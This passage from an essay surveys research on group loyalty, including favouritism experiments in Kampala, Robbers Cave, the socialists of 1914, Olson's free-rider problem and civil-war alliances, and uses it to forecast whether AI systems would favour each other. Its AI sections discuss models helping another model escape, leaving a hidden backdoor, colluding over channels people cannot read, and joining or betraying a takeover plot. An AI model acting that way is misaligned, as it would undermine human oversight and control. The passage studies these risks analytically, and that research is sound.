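| Ten small coins, egoists only | No reliable ethnic difference | 23 to 52 shillings more to a member of the giver's ethnic group |
| Two large coins, when the giver favoured one recipient | No reliable ethnic difference | The member of the giver's ethnic group was 12 to 29 percentage points more likely to be the favoured one |

The ranges cover different ways of deciding who counted as a member of the same group. This was difficult because participants who guessed a stranger's ethnicity from a photograph were right only about half the time.

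People showed no ethnic preference when nobody could trace the gift to them, even though ethnicity usually matters much more than a taste for Klee's paintings. But the most selfish players began to favour their own group when others could see them. Habyarimana and colleagues infer that Kampala's ethnic groups have norms of mutual help, and that people follow these norms when breaking them could have consequences. The evidence is firmer for the game with ten coins than for the game with two, where the researchers could not reliably show that being seen changed the amount of favouritism.

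The participants also played a prisoner's dilemma with their faces visible. Each had a 1,000-shilling note and could keep it or put it into a joint project, which increased the money by half and split it equally between the two players. If both contributed, each ended up with 1,500. If only one contributed, the contributor got 750 and the other got 1,750. Contributing cost a player 250 shillings whatever the partner did. But a partner's contribution was worth 750, so a player would come out ahead on average if contributing raised the chance that the partner also contributed by more than about 33 percentage points.

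In Habyarimana and colleagues' experiment, participants were 18 percentage points more likely to contribute when their partner belonged to their own ethnic group, and among egoists the gap was 29 points. The players chose at the same time, so contributing couldn't influence the partner's choice. The researchers acknowledge that some players may have felt as though it could, and that others may have thought it best to cooperate as long as their partner did too. Both possibilities involve expectations about the partner, and neither requires caring more about members of one's own group.

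The researchers then added a third player, who could give up 500 shillings to wipe out the earnings of either of the others. Contributions rose from 56% to 62%, and the ethnic gap disappeared. Perhaps people who can count on an enforcer need less reassurance from a shared label. The enforcers' own behaviour is harder for the expected-return view to explain, because they gave up money to uphold a rule among people they wouldn't play with again. When a player refused to contribute, enforcers who were not egoists punished that player 58% of the time if all three players belonged to the same ethnic group, and 35% of the time otherwise.

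Another game suggested how people might face consequences in real life. The researchers offered 148 participants up to 20,000 shillings, more than half of an average month's income, to find a stranger using only a name, a photograph and a parish. Participants succeeded 43% of the time when the stranger shared their ethnicity and 28% of the time otherwise, so it may be easier to find a cheat, or someone who owes a favour, within one's own ethnic group. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Ethnic Identity, Collective Action and Conflict*, a summary of the project, adds that norms of this kind may be easier to change than deeply held ethnic antipathies.

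### Boys at a summer camp

The best-known evidence that mutual dependence matters predates the minimal group experiments. In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys aged about eleven to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys came from similar homes and did not know each other. The staff divided them into two groups, which spent about a week apart, swimming, hiking and making camp. The groups named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles.

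The staff then arranged a tournament with prizes only for the winning side. Within days the boys were insulting each other, burning flags and raiding cabins. Bringing the groups together for meals and films did little good. Relations improved when the staff created problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a water supply failure and a truck that wouldn't start. By the end of the camp the boys were mixing much more freely, and many had made friends in the other group.

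The boys were Rattlers and Eagles throughout, but how they treated each other changed with what they stood to gain from each other. The group labels alone cannot easily explain that change. However, the boys in each group had lived and camped together before the tournament began, so they already shared much more than a label.

Gina Perry, a psychologist who examined the archives and interviewed former campers for her book *The Lost Boys* (2018), argued that the staff did much more to provoke the conflict than Sherif admitted. She also described a camp Sherif had run the year before, where the boys refused to turn on each other despite the staff's tricks. Durrheim and colleagues report that Sherif had to abandon one camp because the two groups allied against the experimenters, and ended another early because of violence.

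Perry's criticism weakens Robbers Cave as evidence that competition naturally produces hostility, because adults who want boys to fight can help cause the fight. It does less to weaken the idea that dependence shapes loyalty. The boys in the abandoned camp study also responded to their situation, and they had most reason to oppose the adults who were manipulating them.

### Favouritism when no return is possible

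Social identity theorists reply that people still show some favouritism towards their group when nobody can return the favour. Brent Simpson argued this using a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. The second player already knows what the first has done, so they can exploit a generous partner without risk and gain nothing further by cooperating. Simpson's second players still cooperated more with members of their own group, and he concluded that they valued the group itself.

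Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune responded with a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must accept the result. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* describes this game as leaving no room, in principle, for expectations about the other player. Dictators favoured their own group when both players knew each other's membership, but not when the recipient didn't know the dictator's group. Yamagishi and Mifune took this to mean that Simpson's players had been protecting their reputations, because people expect more from members of their own group and think badly of those who are stingy.

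This is a good answer, but it makes the view harder to refute. The expected return was at first money, and now it is a good reputation among strangers who will never meet the giver. Everyone has a reputation to protect in almost any situation where others know their group, so the result supports Yamagishi only if a person who valued the group for its own sake would give just as much in secret. Some might not, just as a football supporter may enjoy being known as a loyal fan and also care whether the team wins.

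Other experiments support neither side as clearly. Lowell Gaertner and Chester Insko varied whether participants depended on others for their rewards, and found that men favoured their group only when they did, whereas women favoured it either way. Stroebe, Lodewijkx and Spears found signs of both motives in the same experiment. In a Japanese replication of the fixed-payment study, Makimura and Yamagishi (2003) used groups whose members interacted instead of minimal groups. They found favouritism even among people who did not depend on others for their rewards, and judged the results inconsistent with both theories. Members of a group that meets can repay each other outside the game, so the finding may apply less to minimal groups.

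It may not be possible to separate the group label from the expectation of a return. Platow, Grace and Smithson sorted some people into minimal groups and encouraged others to think of themselves as individuals. Only those in groups came to believe that their outcomes depended on one another. If a label alone can make people believe this, it could cause favouritism through p·r even where no return exists. Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues (2026), in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, still describe the role of expected cooperation in favouritism as elusive.

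The experiments support the expected-return view more strongly than its opponents allow, but not the purely calculating version that Rabbie and his colleagues proposed. People usually favour strangers from their group less, and sometimes not at all, when nobody can trace or repay the favour. They also act on expectations that are plainly false. A theory of human group loyalty has to account for both findings, though acting on false expectations is the more worrying one for AI systems.

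### The forecast for AI systems

An AI system that follows this pattern will favour whoever can benefit it, and will treat being an AI only as a clue to who that is. If its continued operation depends on its developers, it has more reason to favour them than to favour an unknown model from another company, just as Rabbie's participants favoured the other group when their money came from that group. AI systems with different goals could still cooperate by repaying each other, as traders do. But without a credible promise of repayment, both being AIs gives them little reason to favour each other.

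The forecast therefore depends on the conditions under which the systems meet. A language-model agent that keeps no memory between tasks can neither repay a favour later nor remember who owes it one. Agents that work together for weeks and keep a shared record of who helped whom can do both. Who can read the record also matters. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, modelled a population whose members share news about each other's reputations only within their own group, and found that this encourages favouritism. If AI agents had a channel that people couldn't read or contribute to, an agent might gain a good reputation there for helping other agents but not for helping people. Letting agents and people see each other's records should weaken the bias, for the same reason that visible first moves did in Yamagishi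 and Kiyonari's games.

An AI has much less reason to expect a return from helping a later model escape, since that model may not know who helped it and nothing obliges it to repay. A system that calculated its expected return correctly would rarely take the risk for that reason alone. A system that had learned from human writing to favour its own group as a rule of thumb might behave differently, since people apply the rule even in experiments where no repayment is possible. The two systems would look alike while repayment was possible, but experimenters could tell them apart by hiding from the recipient that the helper is an AI and removing any chance of a later meeting. If a model still favoured other AIs under those conditions, neither an expected return nor concern for its reputation could easily explain it.

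## The view that interests divide wide categories

A dock worker in Hamburg in 1900 belonged to the same class as a dock worker in Marseille, but his employer, trade, church and country could each give him interests that conflicted with the other man's. On this view, these narrower interests usually outweigh the shared one. He may well have felt some warmth towards other workers, so the weight w in the inequality w·b + p·r + s > c can be above zero. But the cost c grows as a category widens, because a wider category includes more people whose aims conflict.

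James Madison made this argument in *Federalist* No. 10 in 1787, defending a large republic against critics who preferred small ones. He feared that a majority with a shared interest would oppress everyone else. In a large country, he argued, people have so many different interests that a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppression, and if one does, its members will find it harder to discover their strength and act together. Carlsmith's point that different goals among AI systems protect people follows the same reasoning.

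### Classes that exist and classes that act

Karl Marx hoped that the working class would act as one, and he tried to explain why it often didn't. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) he wrote that capitalism had given workers a common situation and interests. This made them a class in relation to their employers, but they would become a class "for itself" only by uniting in struggle. Later Marxists turned this into a distinction between a class in itself, whose members share the same position, and a class for itself, whose members know this and act on it.

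Marx's clearest example of a class that could not act together was the French peasantry, in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852). Millions of families worked small plots in similar ways and with similar debts, but each grew most of what it ate and had little to do with the others. Marx compared them to potatoes in a sack. They had no national organisation to defend their interests, and he thought this was why they looked to a strong ruler to do so. They were still better placed to unite than the members of a thin category, because they all had to pay taxes and mortgages.

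Marx expected factory workers to unite more easily, since factories brought them together. But he and Friedrich Engels admitted in the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) that competition between workers kept breaking up their organisations. In a letter of 1870, Marx described an English working class split into two hostile camps. He wrote that the English worker saw the Irish immigrant as a competitor who lowered his wages, and by comparison saw himself as a member of the ruling nation. Marx believed that the workers' common interest would eventually prevail. The outbreak of war in 1914 tested that belief.

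### August 1914

The Second International was a federation of socialist and labour parties, founded in Paris in 1889. At its 1907 congress in Stuttgart, delegates resolved that if war threatened, workers and their representatives in parliament must do everything they could to prevent it. If war came anyway, they were to work to end it quickly and use the crisis to hasten the fall of capitalism. Delegates repeated the pledge at a special congress in Basel in 1912.

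The pledge left each party to choose its own methods. In 1910 the Frenchman Édouard Vaillant and the Briton Keir Hardie had proposed a general strike against war, but the congress put off a decision. Opponents of such plans had long argued that a strike would do most harm to the country with the best organised workers and leave it open to invasion by one whose workers were less organised. No party wanted to strike alone, and none could be sure the others would join.

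The German Social Democrats were the strongest party in the International, with about a million members and more than a third of the vote in the 1912 election. On 3 August 1914 their deputies voted 78 to 14 to support war credits, the loans that would pay for the war. The next day they all voted for the credits, including the fourteen, who followed party discipline. The French socialists voted for credits the same day and had two ministers in the government before the end of the month. The leaders of the Austrian party backed the war, and so did most of the British Labour Party, whose chairman, Ramsay MacDonald, resigned in protest.

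Some socialists kept the pledge. Serbia's two socialist deputies voted against war credits even though Austria-Hungary had just attacked their country. In Russia, the Bolshevik and Menshevik deputies refused to vote for credits and walked out of parliament. The government later exiled the Bolshevik deputies to Siberia. Karl Liebknecht, one of the fourteen Germans, voted alone against further credits in December 1914. Britain's small Independent Labour Party opposed the war, and the Italian party opposed joining it in 1915. That year, opponents of the war from eleven countries met in the Swiss village of Zimmerwald. Leon Trotsky recalled them joking that all the internationalists could fit in four coaches.

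Historians offer several explanations. Georges Haupt's *Socialism and the Great War* (1972) emphasises that the war took socialists by surprise. The International's leaders met in Brussels on 29 July and called a congress in Paris for 9 August, but by then the armies were fighting. Every government also described its war as defensive. German socialists could tell themselves they were resisting the Russian tsar, whom Marx and Engels had regarded as the main support of reaction in Europe, and French socialists could say they were protecting a republic from the German emperor.

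The German party also feared for its survival. Friedrich Ebert took its funds to Zurich in case the government banned it, and union leaders agreed to suspend strikes, hoping that the state would leave the unions alone. Many historians add that workers now had more to lose if their country was defeated. They had won votes, legal unions and some social insurance from their own states, not from the International.

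Patriotic excitement explains less than people once thought. Hundreds of thousands of Germans marched against war in late July, and Jeffrey Verhey, in *The Spirit of 1914* (2000), found that enthusiasm for the war was far from universal. But workers obeyed when the army called them up. According to the historian Jean-Jacques Becker, the French authorities had feared that up to 13% of men would refuse the call-up, but about 1.5% did. A man who refused alone faced prosecution and would not have stopped the war.

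These events are strong evidence that a shared class did not override other loyalties, even though it had an organisation, a written pledge and 25 years of congresses. They are weaker evidence that narrow interests beat wide categories, because millions of soldiers risked their lives for their nations, and a nation is also a wide category whose members mostly never meet. National loyalty held partly because states could punish people who refused to fight, which is the deciding factor in the next view.

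### Why people who agree may still not act

The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group may fail to act even when all its members want the same thing. Suppose workers are campaigning for higher pay. Every $100 a worker gives to the campaign wins $500 in extra wages, shared equally among the whole workforce, including those who gave nothing. The table shows how one worker fares in a workshop of 4 and in a factory of 1,000.

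| | Workshop of 4 | Factory of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Her share of the gain from her own $100 | $125 | $0.50 |
| Her net gain if everyone gives | $400 | $400 |
| Her net gain if everyone but her gives | $375 | $499.50 |
| Her net gain if she alone gives | $25 | −$99.50 |

Whatever the others do, she does best by giving in the workshop and by keeping her $100 in the factory. Yet each factory worker would be $400 better off if they all gave. Economists call someone who benefits without paying a free rider. Every worker wants the raise, so the problem doesn't come from hostility or different goals.

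Olson concluded that large groups seldom serve their common interests unless they can compel members to contribute or offer them something that non-contributors don't get, such as insurance. He pointed out that over 90% of American union members stayed away from meetings, yet over 90% voted to make membership compulsory. These facts are consistent because a worker may want everyone to pay, herself included, without wanting to be the only one who does. Olson also argued that if workers rationally pursue their own interests, the kind of class struggle Marx predicted will not happen.

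Olson's argument depends on how much people care about fellow members. When the factory worker gives $100, the other 999 workers gain $499.50 between them, so she would give if she valued each dollar of theirs at 20 cents of her own. Chen and Li's players who were ahead put a weight of about 0.47 on a fellow member's payoff and the rest on their own, far more than she would need. If workers put that weight on the payoffs of all their colleagues, the free-rider problem would disappear. People probably don't extend it this far, since unions have so often had to rely on compulsory membership and picket lines.

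People are less selfish than the simplest version of the argument assumes. In public goods games, players usually contribute between 40% and 60% of their money when they play once, according to John Ledyard's 1995 survey of the experiments. Contributions fall as the game is repeated. Many people seem willing to contribute at first but stop when others don't contribute.

### Allies in Zambia and rivals in Malawi

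Interests can also determine which category people act on. The Chewa and Tumbuka peoples live on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi, which colonial administrators drew with little regard for who lived there. The political scientist Daniel Posner used the border as a natural experiment, a case in which one condition happens to differ while others are much the same. In *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004), he reports that the cultural differences between Chewas and Tumbukas are identical in the two countries, but that the division matters politically only in Malawi, where the two peoples are adversaries. In Zambia they are allies.

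Posner explains this by the size of the groups. In Malawi, both Chewas and Tumbukas are large enough groups to be useful to a politician building a following, so parties compete along that line. In Zambia, each group is only a few per cent of the population, too small to win much alone, so both do better in a wider bloc of people from the east of the country. A Tumbuka man might therefore regard a Chewa candidate as part of his own group in Zambia and as an opponent a few miles away in Malawi.

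The policies of Malawi's first leader, Hastings Banda, are a rival explanation. He promoted Chewa culture and made Chewa the national language, which gave Tumbukas a reason for resentment that they did not have in Zambia. But group size may help explain his policies too, since he could hope to gain more from favouring a large group than a small one.

The comparison is evidence against the idea that a label always has the same influence on people. Wide categories can still win, as in Zambia, where Chewas and Tumbukas sided with each other as easterners. People seem to settle on a category large enough to win something and small enough that each member's share is worth having.

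### Arab unity

Arab nationalists appealed to much more than a shared label. Their audience had a common literary language, a largely shared religion, a memory of foreign rule and, after 1948, a common enemy in Israel. In the 1950s the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser was popular across the region, and most Arab governments said they believed in unity.

In February 1958 Egypt and Syria merged to form the United Arab Republic. Syrian officers and politicians had asked for the union, partly because they feared a communist takeover at home. Nasser agreed on condition that Syria dissolve its political parties and accept a single central government. Egyptian officials then took many of the important posts in Syria, and Syrian officers lost influence over their own army. In July 1961 Nasser nationalised banks and large companies, which alienated Syrian business owners. That September, Syrian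 officers seized power in Damascus and withdrew Syria from the union.

Revolutionaries overthrew the Iraqi monarchy in July 1958, and many people expected them to bring Iraq into the union of Egypt and Syria. Their leader, Abd al-Karim Qasim, refused and became a rival of Egypt's president, Nasser. Later, branches of the Baath party, which was committed to Arab unity, ruled both Syria and Iraq. The two governments became bitter enemies, and Syria supported non-Arab Iran in its war with Iraq in the 1980s.

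In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt studied Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979. He concluded that states mostly ally against whichever state threatens them most, judging the threat by that state's strength, nearness, capacity to attack and apparent intentions. Shared ideology mattered less, especially when a state felt insecure. Walt noticed that an ideology can even divide its followers if it calls on them to unite under one leader, because only one ruler can lead and each therefore threatens the rest. The Arab monarchies had less trouble cooperating, since a king could support another king without giving up his own throne.

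Arab governments sometimes made sacrifices to act together, as in the war and oil embargo of 1973. They faced a common opponent then, and none had to surrender power to another. The failure of the union of Egypt and Syria is better evidence about solidarity that requires people to give up control over their own affairs.

### Changing sides in civil wars

Civil wars put loyalty under more pressure than diplomacy does, because choosing the wrong side can be fatal. Fotini Christia, who spent years studying civil wars, especially in Afghanistan and Bosnia, argues in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) that relative power, not shared identity, drives the choice of allies. She found that sworn enemies often became allies, that Christian groups did not always stand together against Muslim ones, and that even groups with a single ethnicity and religion split.

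Her explanation is that each group wants to belong to a minimum winning coalition, an alliance just strong enough to win. A larger alliance would also win, but its members would share power with more partners. Suppose that three militias have 45, 30 and 25 units of strength, and that the winners will divide power in proportion to what each contributed. The weakest militia would get 36% of the power if it won with the strongest, and 45% if it won with the middle one. The middle militia would get 40% with the strongest and 55% with the weakest. The two smaller militias therefore have a reason to ally, whatever their religions.

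Weaker militias also have reason to fear allying with the strongest one. No outside authority can enforce a promise to share power after the war, so a weak militia may help win the war and then lose everything to its stronger ally. Christia argues that groups will therefore often defect, which prolongs the war. Once one militia is strong enough to win alone, the others join it if they can trust it not to strip them of power afterwards, and otherwise fight on.

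Alliances shifted quickly in Afghanistan's civil war of the 1990s. The Uzbek general Abdul Rashid Dostum was first an ally and then an enemy of the Tajik commander Ahmad Shah Massoud. In May 1997 Abdul Malik Pahlawan, another Uzbek leader, agreed to share power with the Taliban, who marched into the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif. According to MIT News, he changed his mind two days later.

Commanders still justified their choices by appealing to identity. Christia found that they chose allies based on power, then looked for something they shared with their new allies and not with their enemies. When the alliance changed, they gave a different justification. She infers that identity did not determine alliances, but that ordinary fighters cared about it, because otherwise their leaders would not have bothered to appeal to it.

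Critics think Christia underrates those fighters. Zachariah Mampilly discusses two wars in his review of her book for *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (2013), which James McAllister introduced. In Sri Lanka, the rebel commander known as Karuna broke with the Tamil Tigers in 2004 and sided with the government. He came from the east of the island, whose people had supplied more of the Tigers' troops and suffered more of the casualties without an equal share of the leadership. On Christia's account, his men should have accepted a new story about who their friends were. Instead, many eastern Tamils stayed with the Tigers or fled Karuna's faction, even though his followers were killing those who stayed with the Tigers. In southern Sudan, many fighters from smaller ethnic groups stayed in a rebel army led mainly by Dinkas when their own commanders left it.

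These fighters took serious risks, and some were probably loyal against their own interests. However, the Tamil Tigers had a common history, a shared enemy and years of comradeship, and they punished deserters brutally, so their loyalty rested on far more than a label. The cases suggest that leaders, who negotiate the deals and collect the rewards, give up loyalty to a category more easily than followers do.

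Followers also change sides. Stathis Kalyvas defines ethnic defection as collaborating with an organisation hostile to one's own ethnic group. In *Ethnic Defection in Civil War* (2008), he argues that it is more common than people usually think. The best predictors are which side controls the territory and how much violence the insurgents have already used. A man whose brother was killed by insurgents may join the government's militia for revenge, but only if there is one to join. Kalyvas therefore emphasises demand, arguing that defection becomes widespread when an army wants local collaborators and has the resources to recruit, pay and protect them. In the Algerian war of independence, for example, far more Algerian Muslims bore arms for France than for the nationalist army.

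Violence between factions of the same ethnic group can also push one of them to side with the state. Staniland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, calls this "fratricidal flipping." He developed the idea from Iraq, where Sunni insurgents joined forces with the state after deadly competition with other insurgents, and tested it on wars in Kashmir and Sri Lanka. If he is right, a faction's closest rivals are sometimes members of its own ethnic group, because they compete for the same recruits, money and territory.

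### How often categories hold

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often a category outweighs people's interests, because historians write mostly about groups that acted together and rarely about the many that never did. Left-handed people have never formed an international movement, for example, and neither have families with three daughters. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 possible groups act together at some point, and that historians study 15 of those and 5 others that failed dramatically. Three-quarters of the groups they study would have acted together, compared with 2% of all possible groups.

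Selection can also work the other way, by favoring cases in which shared identity failed to hold a group together. People remember 1914 because the socialists broke a public promise, while a mutual aid society that paid its members' funeral costs for fifty years attracts less attention. Christia's sample has a similar bias. She tested her theory on fifty-three multiparty civil wars, and a war in which shared identity united everyone into two stable camps might not have counted as multiparty.

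One remedy is to count the cases in which something could have happened but didn't. James Fearon and David Laitin did this for ethnic violence in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), comparing the violence that occurred in Africa between the 1960s and the late 1970s with the number of pairs of neighbouring ethnic groups that might have fought. In an average year, about 5 in every 10,000 pairs had a violent conflict. At that rate, about one pair in a hundred would fight within twenty years.

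Fearon and Laitin attribute peace between groups to how communities handle quarrels between individuals. If a trader cheats a customer from another group, the customer's relatives may not know which trader did it, but the trader's own community probably does. If that community punishes the trader, the quarrel ends there; otherwise, the customer's group may retaliate against anyone from the trader's group, and the violence can spread. Group loyalty can therefore help keep the peace, as long as it includes willingness to discipline members who wrong outsiders.

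Their later study, *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), makes a similar point about larger wars. A country's ethnic and religious makeup did not explain its risk of civil war. Poverty, political instability, rough terrain and a large population did, because they make it easier for rebels to recruit and hide.

But two groups whose members are strongly loyal to their own side will live in peace if they have nothing to fight over. People may favour their own kin in jobs and marriages every day without attacking anyone. The figure of 5 in 10,000 shows how rarely ethnic difference alone leads to violence, but it doesn't measure how often ethnic loyalty changes what people do.

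Ernest Gellner made a rougher count that comes closer to measuring solidarity. In *Nations and Nationalism* (1983), he estimated that the world had about 8,000 languages and, generously, 800 effective nationalist movements, and concluded that at most one potential nationalism in ten had become a real one. His numbers are guesses, and many small language communities may never have wanted a state. Even so, people who share a language usually also share a homeland, relatives and customs, so a group that shared only a label would presumably be less likely to form such a movement.

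| What was counted | Result | Why it isn't a rate of override |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist parties in seven European countries at war in August 1914 | Two refused war credits | Seven is a small number, and the parties were well organised |
| Possible nationalisms, by Gellner's estimate | About one in ten became a movement | Nationalists often expect to gain from a state of their own |
| Original parties in Christia's civil wars | On average 46% in each war split | These groups already existed and were already fighting |
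| Alliances in Christia's civil wars | About 0.33 changes a year | Allies may have stayed together out of interest |
| Neighbouring African ethnic groups, from Fearon and Laitin | About 5 violent pairs in 10,000 a year | Peace doesn't show that members were disloyal |

Christia's figures can support either side. An average of one alliance change every three years is a lot if identity is supposed to make alliances permanent, but it also means that most alliances lasted through most years. More than half of the original parties did not split, despite being in danger.

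Cases where group membership overrides a person's own interests are harder to count than any of these. Counting them would require a list of occasions when the two conflicted and a record of what each person did. Nobody seems to have compiled one, so no percentage is defensible. We can defend the weaker claim that most wide categories never produce collective action, and that organised groups with a shared history often split when staying together becomes dangerous. Gellner's one in ten is a reasonable upper guess for how often a thin category leads to collective action. Override must be rarer still, because some of the people who take part expect to benefit.

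### Divisions among AI systems

"AI" is a very wide category. If interests divide wide categories, AI systems with different goals will have little reason to act as a bloc, and narrower ties will matter more. A system might side with other instances of itself, with systems that share its goal, or with the developer that keeps it running. Rival systems would compete for computing power and influence, much as the English and Irish workers in Marx's letter competed for jobs. The view also predicts that some AI systems and people will side together against other AI systems and people.

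Power would shape these coalitions. A weak AI system that helped a stronger one seize control would face the same problem as Christia's weaker militias, because no one could make the winner keep its promises. It might do better to tell people about the plot, if they could make it a credible offer. Kalyvas's work suggests that such defection depends heavily on the other side's demand for defectors. Developers who want AI systems to report on each other would have to recruit them to do so, control the setting they work in, and protect or reward those that report.

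This forecast is reassuring only if the systems' interests diverge. If Carlsmith is right that models from different laboratories will have similar values, little will divide them. Copies of a single model are an even harder case for Olson's argument. In the factory example, each worker gains by holding back while the others give. If a thousand copies always make the same choice, no copy can hold back alone, and they must choose between $400 each and nothing. As in Olson's small workshop, if only a few systems were capable enough to matter, each might gain from contributing regardless of what the others did.

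Diverging goals also give less protection when helping another AI requires as little sacrifice as leaving the hidden backdoor. The historical cases mostly concern people who had a great deal to lose, so they offer little evidence about such small favours.

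## The view that institutions and threats make a category bind

A French miner in 1914 had never met most French people or most miners, yet he fought alongside the French against an army that included miners. On this view, the nation won his loyalty because it had schools, tax offices, an army and an enemy, while his class had a federation that held a congress every few years. A category of strangers can outweigh personal interests, but only after people have built institutions around it.

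Compulsion is the simplest mechanism to set up. In Olson's factory, a worker who keeps her $100 is $99.50 better off than if she had paid, whatever the others do. A $100 fine for not paying makes paying the better choice, as does a $1,000 fine if inspectors catch one evader in ten. All thousand workers then pay, and they are all better off. In the inequality w·b + p·r + s > c, the fine raises s and also gives each worker more reason to expect the others to contribute.

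But someone who pays to avoid a fine is acting in her own interest, so this isn't override. Supporters of this view make the bolder claim that institutions also raise w. Children who spend years learning about their country may grow up to care about people they will never meet, and may make sacrifices for those people that no official could have forced.

### Strangers who die for each other

Benedict Anderson's *Imagined Communities* (1983) gives the best-known account of how this happens. He defines a nation as an imagined political community because members of even the smallest nation never meet most of the others but still think of them as fellows. On his account, any community larger than a village depends on imagination, so calling nations imagined doesn't mean they are fake. Members picture their nation as "a deep, horizontal comradeship", however unequal it is, and Anderson thinks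 this explains why millions have been willing to die for their nations.

Anderson's favourite example is the tomb of the unknown soldier, which moves people although nobody knows who is in it. He argues that a Tomb of the Unknown Marxist would seem absurd because Marxism barely addresses death. Dying for a nation can seem meaningful, in his view, because a nation, like a religion, seems to have an ancient past and an endless future.

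Much of this was unplanned. Early printers sold Latin books to a small educated public across Europe. After about 150 years they had saturated that market and turned to the many more people who read only their own language. Luther's works made up at least a third of the German-language books sold between 1518 and 1525. Kings also settled on particular languages for their courts and offices for convenience. People who read the same printed language could then begin to think of themselves as one public.

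Colonial officials used censuses and maps to sort people into categories, and Anderson argues that the nationalists who later opposed colonial rule inherited those categories. His evidence comes from Southeast Asia, and he leaves open whether the argument holds elsewhere. More generally, he explains how strangers could come to see themselves as a people, but he does not measure how much that feeling, beyond the fear of punishment, leads men to serve when a government drafts them.

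The historian Eugen Weber described a more deliberate process in *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976). According to a government survey of 1863, people did not speak French in 8,381 of France's 37,510 communes. Many rural people thought of their own district as their country. Between 1870 and 1914 the state built local roads and railways, which drew villages into national markets. Laws of 1881 and 1882 made primary school free and then compulsory. Teachers taught in French, and some made a child who spoke the local language carry a token until another child spoke it. Conscription then put young men from the villages in barracks with men from other regions.

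Critics such as Charles Tilly objected that Weber exaggerated how isolated the villages had been, since peasants had long sold goods in distant markets and travelled to find work. Thousands of rural people also took up arms in 1851 to defend the republic against a coup. If the critics are right, the schools and barracks strengthened a loyalty that many peasants already had.

### Two districts on either side of a border

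A history of one country can't show what would have happened without the schools. *Tribe or Nation* (2004), by the economist Edward Miguel, compares two nearby rural districts, one in western Kenya and one in western Tanzania, with much the same geography, history and colonial institutions. But after independence, Tanzania's government promoted Swahili as a national language, taught a national identity in schools and reformed local government. Kenya's governments did much less of this.

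In the Kenyan district, communities with an average level of ethnic diversity had 25% less primary school funding per pupil than communities with a single ethnic group. In the Tanzanian district the gap was close to zero. Miguel found a similar pattern for school buildings and the upkeep of wells.

*Ethnic Diversity, Social Sanctions, and Public Goods in Kenya* (Miguel and Gugerty, 2004) suggests why diverse communities struggle to fund public goods. School committees in diverse parts of western Kenya imposed fewer sanctions on people who failed to pay their share. In the inequality, diversity seems to lower s. A shared national identity may make it easier to discipline a neighbour from another group without starting an ethnic quarrel.

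Miguel compared only two countries and had no data from before the policies began. Kenya and Tanzania differ in many other ways, any of which could have contributed to the gap. Still, the result is encouraging for this view because the policies came before Tanzania's only major war, against Uganda in 1978 and 1979, which suggests that a state may not need an enemy to build a nation.

### What a football match can do

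National loyalty can also grow much faster than schools could build it. *Building Nations through Shared Experiences* (Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante, 2020) uses surveys that asked people in African countries whether they identified more with their ethnic group or their nation. Some interviews happened to take place around the time of national football matches, so the researchers could compare people interviewed in the 15 days before an official match with people interviewed in the 15 days after.

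The figures below come from *Correction to “Building Nations through Shared Experiences”* (Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante, 2024), which fixed some data errors. After a victory, people were 4.2 percentage points (29%) less likely to put their ethnic group first, which implies a drop from roughly 14% of people to 10%. Trust in other ethnic groups rose by 30%. Victories in friendly matches had no such effect, and victories over traditional rivals had a larger one. People did not become measurably more hostile to foreign neighbours, which fits Brewer's point that attachment to a group does not require hatred of outsiders.

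The researchers first emphasised winning, but the corrected figures show a smaller difference between victories and draws. Perhaps following the team together matters as much as the result. The effect also did not vary reliably with whether a neighbourhood had schools, post offices and paved roads. This counts a little against Weber's account, although those facilities are a crude measure of what the state does.

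People may say they trust their neighbours and still behave as before, so the researchers also studied conflict. They compared 109 cases in which a country either barely qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations or barely missed out. The countries that qualified had about 8% fewer conflict events in the 25 weeks after qualification. The reduction was about as large in the second half of this period, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

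Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues concluded that a general good mood did not explain the changes in attitude. But people did not have to give up anything to feel more Ghanaian for a fortnight. The study shows how easily events can change which group membership is active, as self-categorisation theory would predict, but not whether people would act on that membership if it required a serious sacrifice.

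### Who deserted from the Union army

Loyalty required a much greater sacrifice in the American Civil War. About one in six Union soldiers died. A private earned $13 a month for much of the war, and the pay often came late. The army caught fewer than half of its roughly 200,000 deserters and executed 147, fewer than one in a thousand. A soldier who cared only about himself had good reason to desert.

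In *Cowards and Heroes* (2003), Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn asked why most Union soldiers did not desert. They used the military records of more than 30,000 men in 303 companies, units of about a hundred men. Soldiers were less likely to desert from companies whose members resembled each other in birthplace, occupation and age. A company's make-up predicted desertion better than measures of ideology, such as support for Lincoln in a soldier's home county, or of morale, such as how well the war had recently been going for the Union.

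This is evidence that people will make serious sacrifices for those they know, but it doesn't show that they will do so for strangers. Men who had enlisted with their neighbours and marched with them for years shared far more than a label. The Union seems to have held its army together partly by placing each man among people he already had reason to care about. A nation can use close ties this way to get sacrifices that the wider category alone might not inspire.

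The same ties could expose a man to punishment after he deserted. According to a review in The American Prospect (2009) of Costa and Kahn's later book, deserters from areas that had opposed Lincoln in 1864 tended to go home and stay there, while the odds of moving away again were nearly three times as high for deserters from areas that had supported him. Costa and Kahn read this as a sign that neighbours made life unpleasant for men who had abandoned their duty. If soldiers foresaw this, s was much larger than the army's weak discipline suggests.

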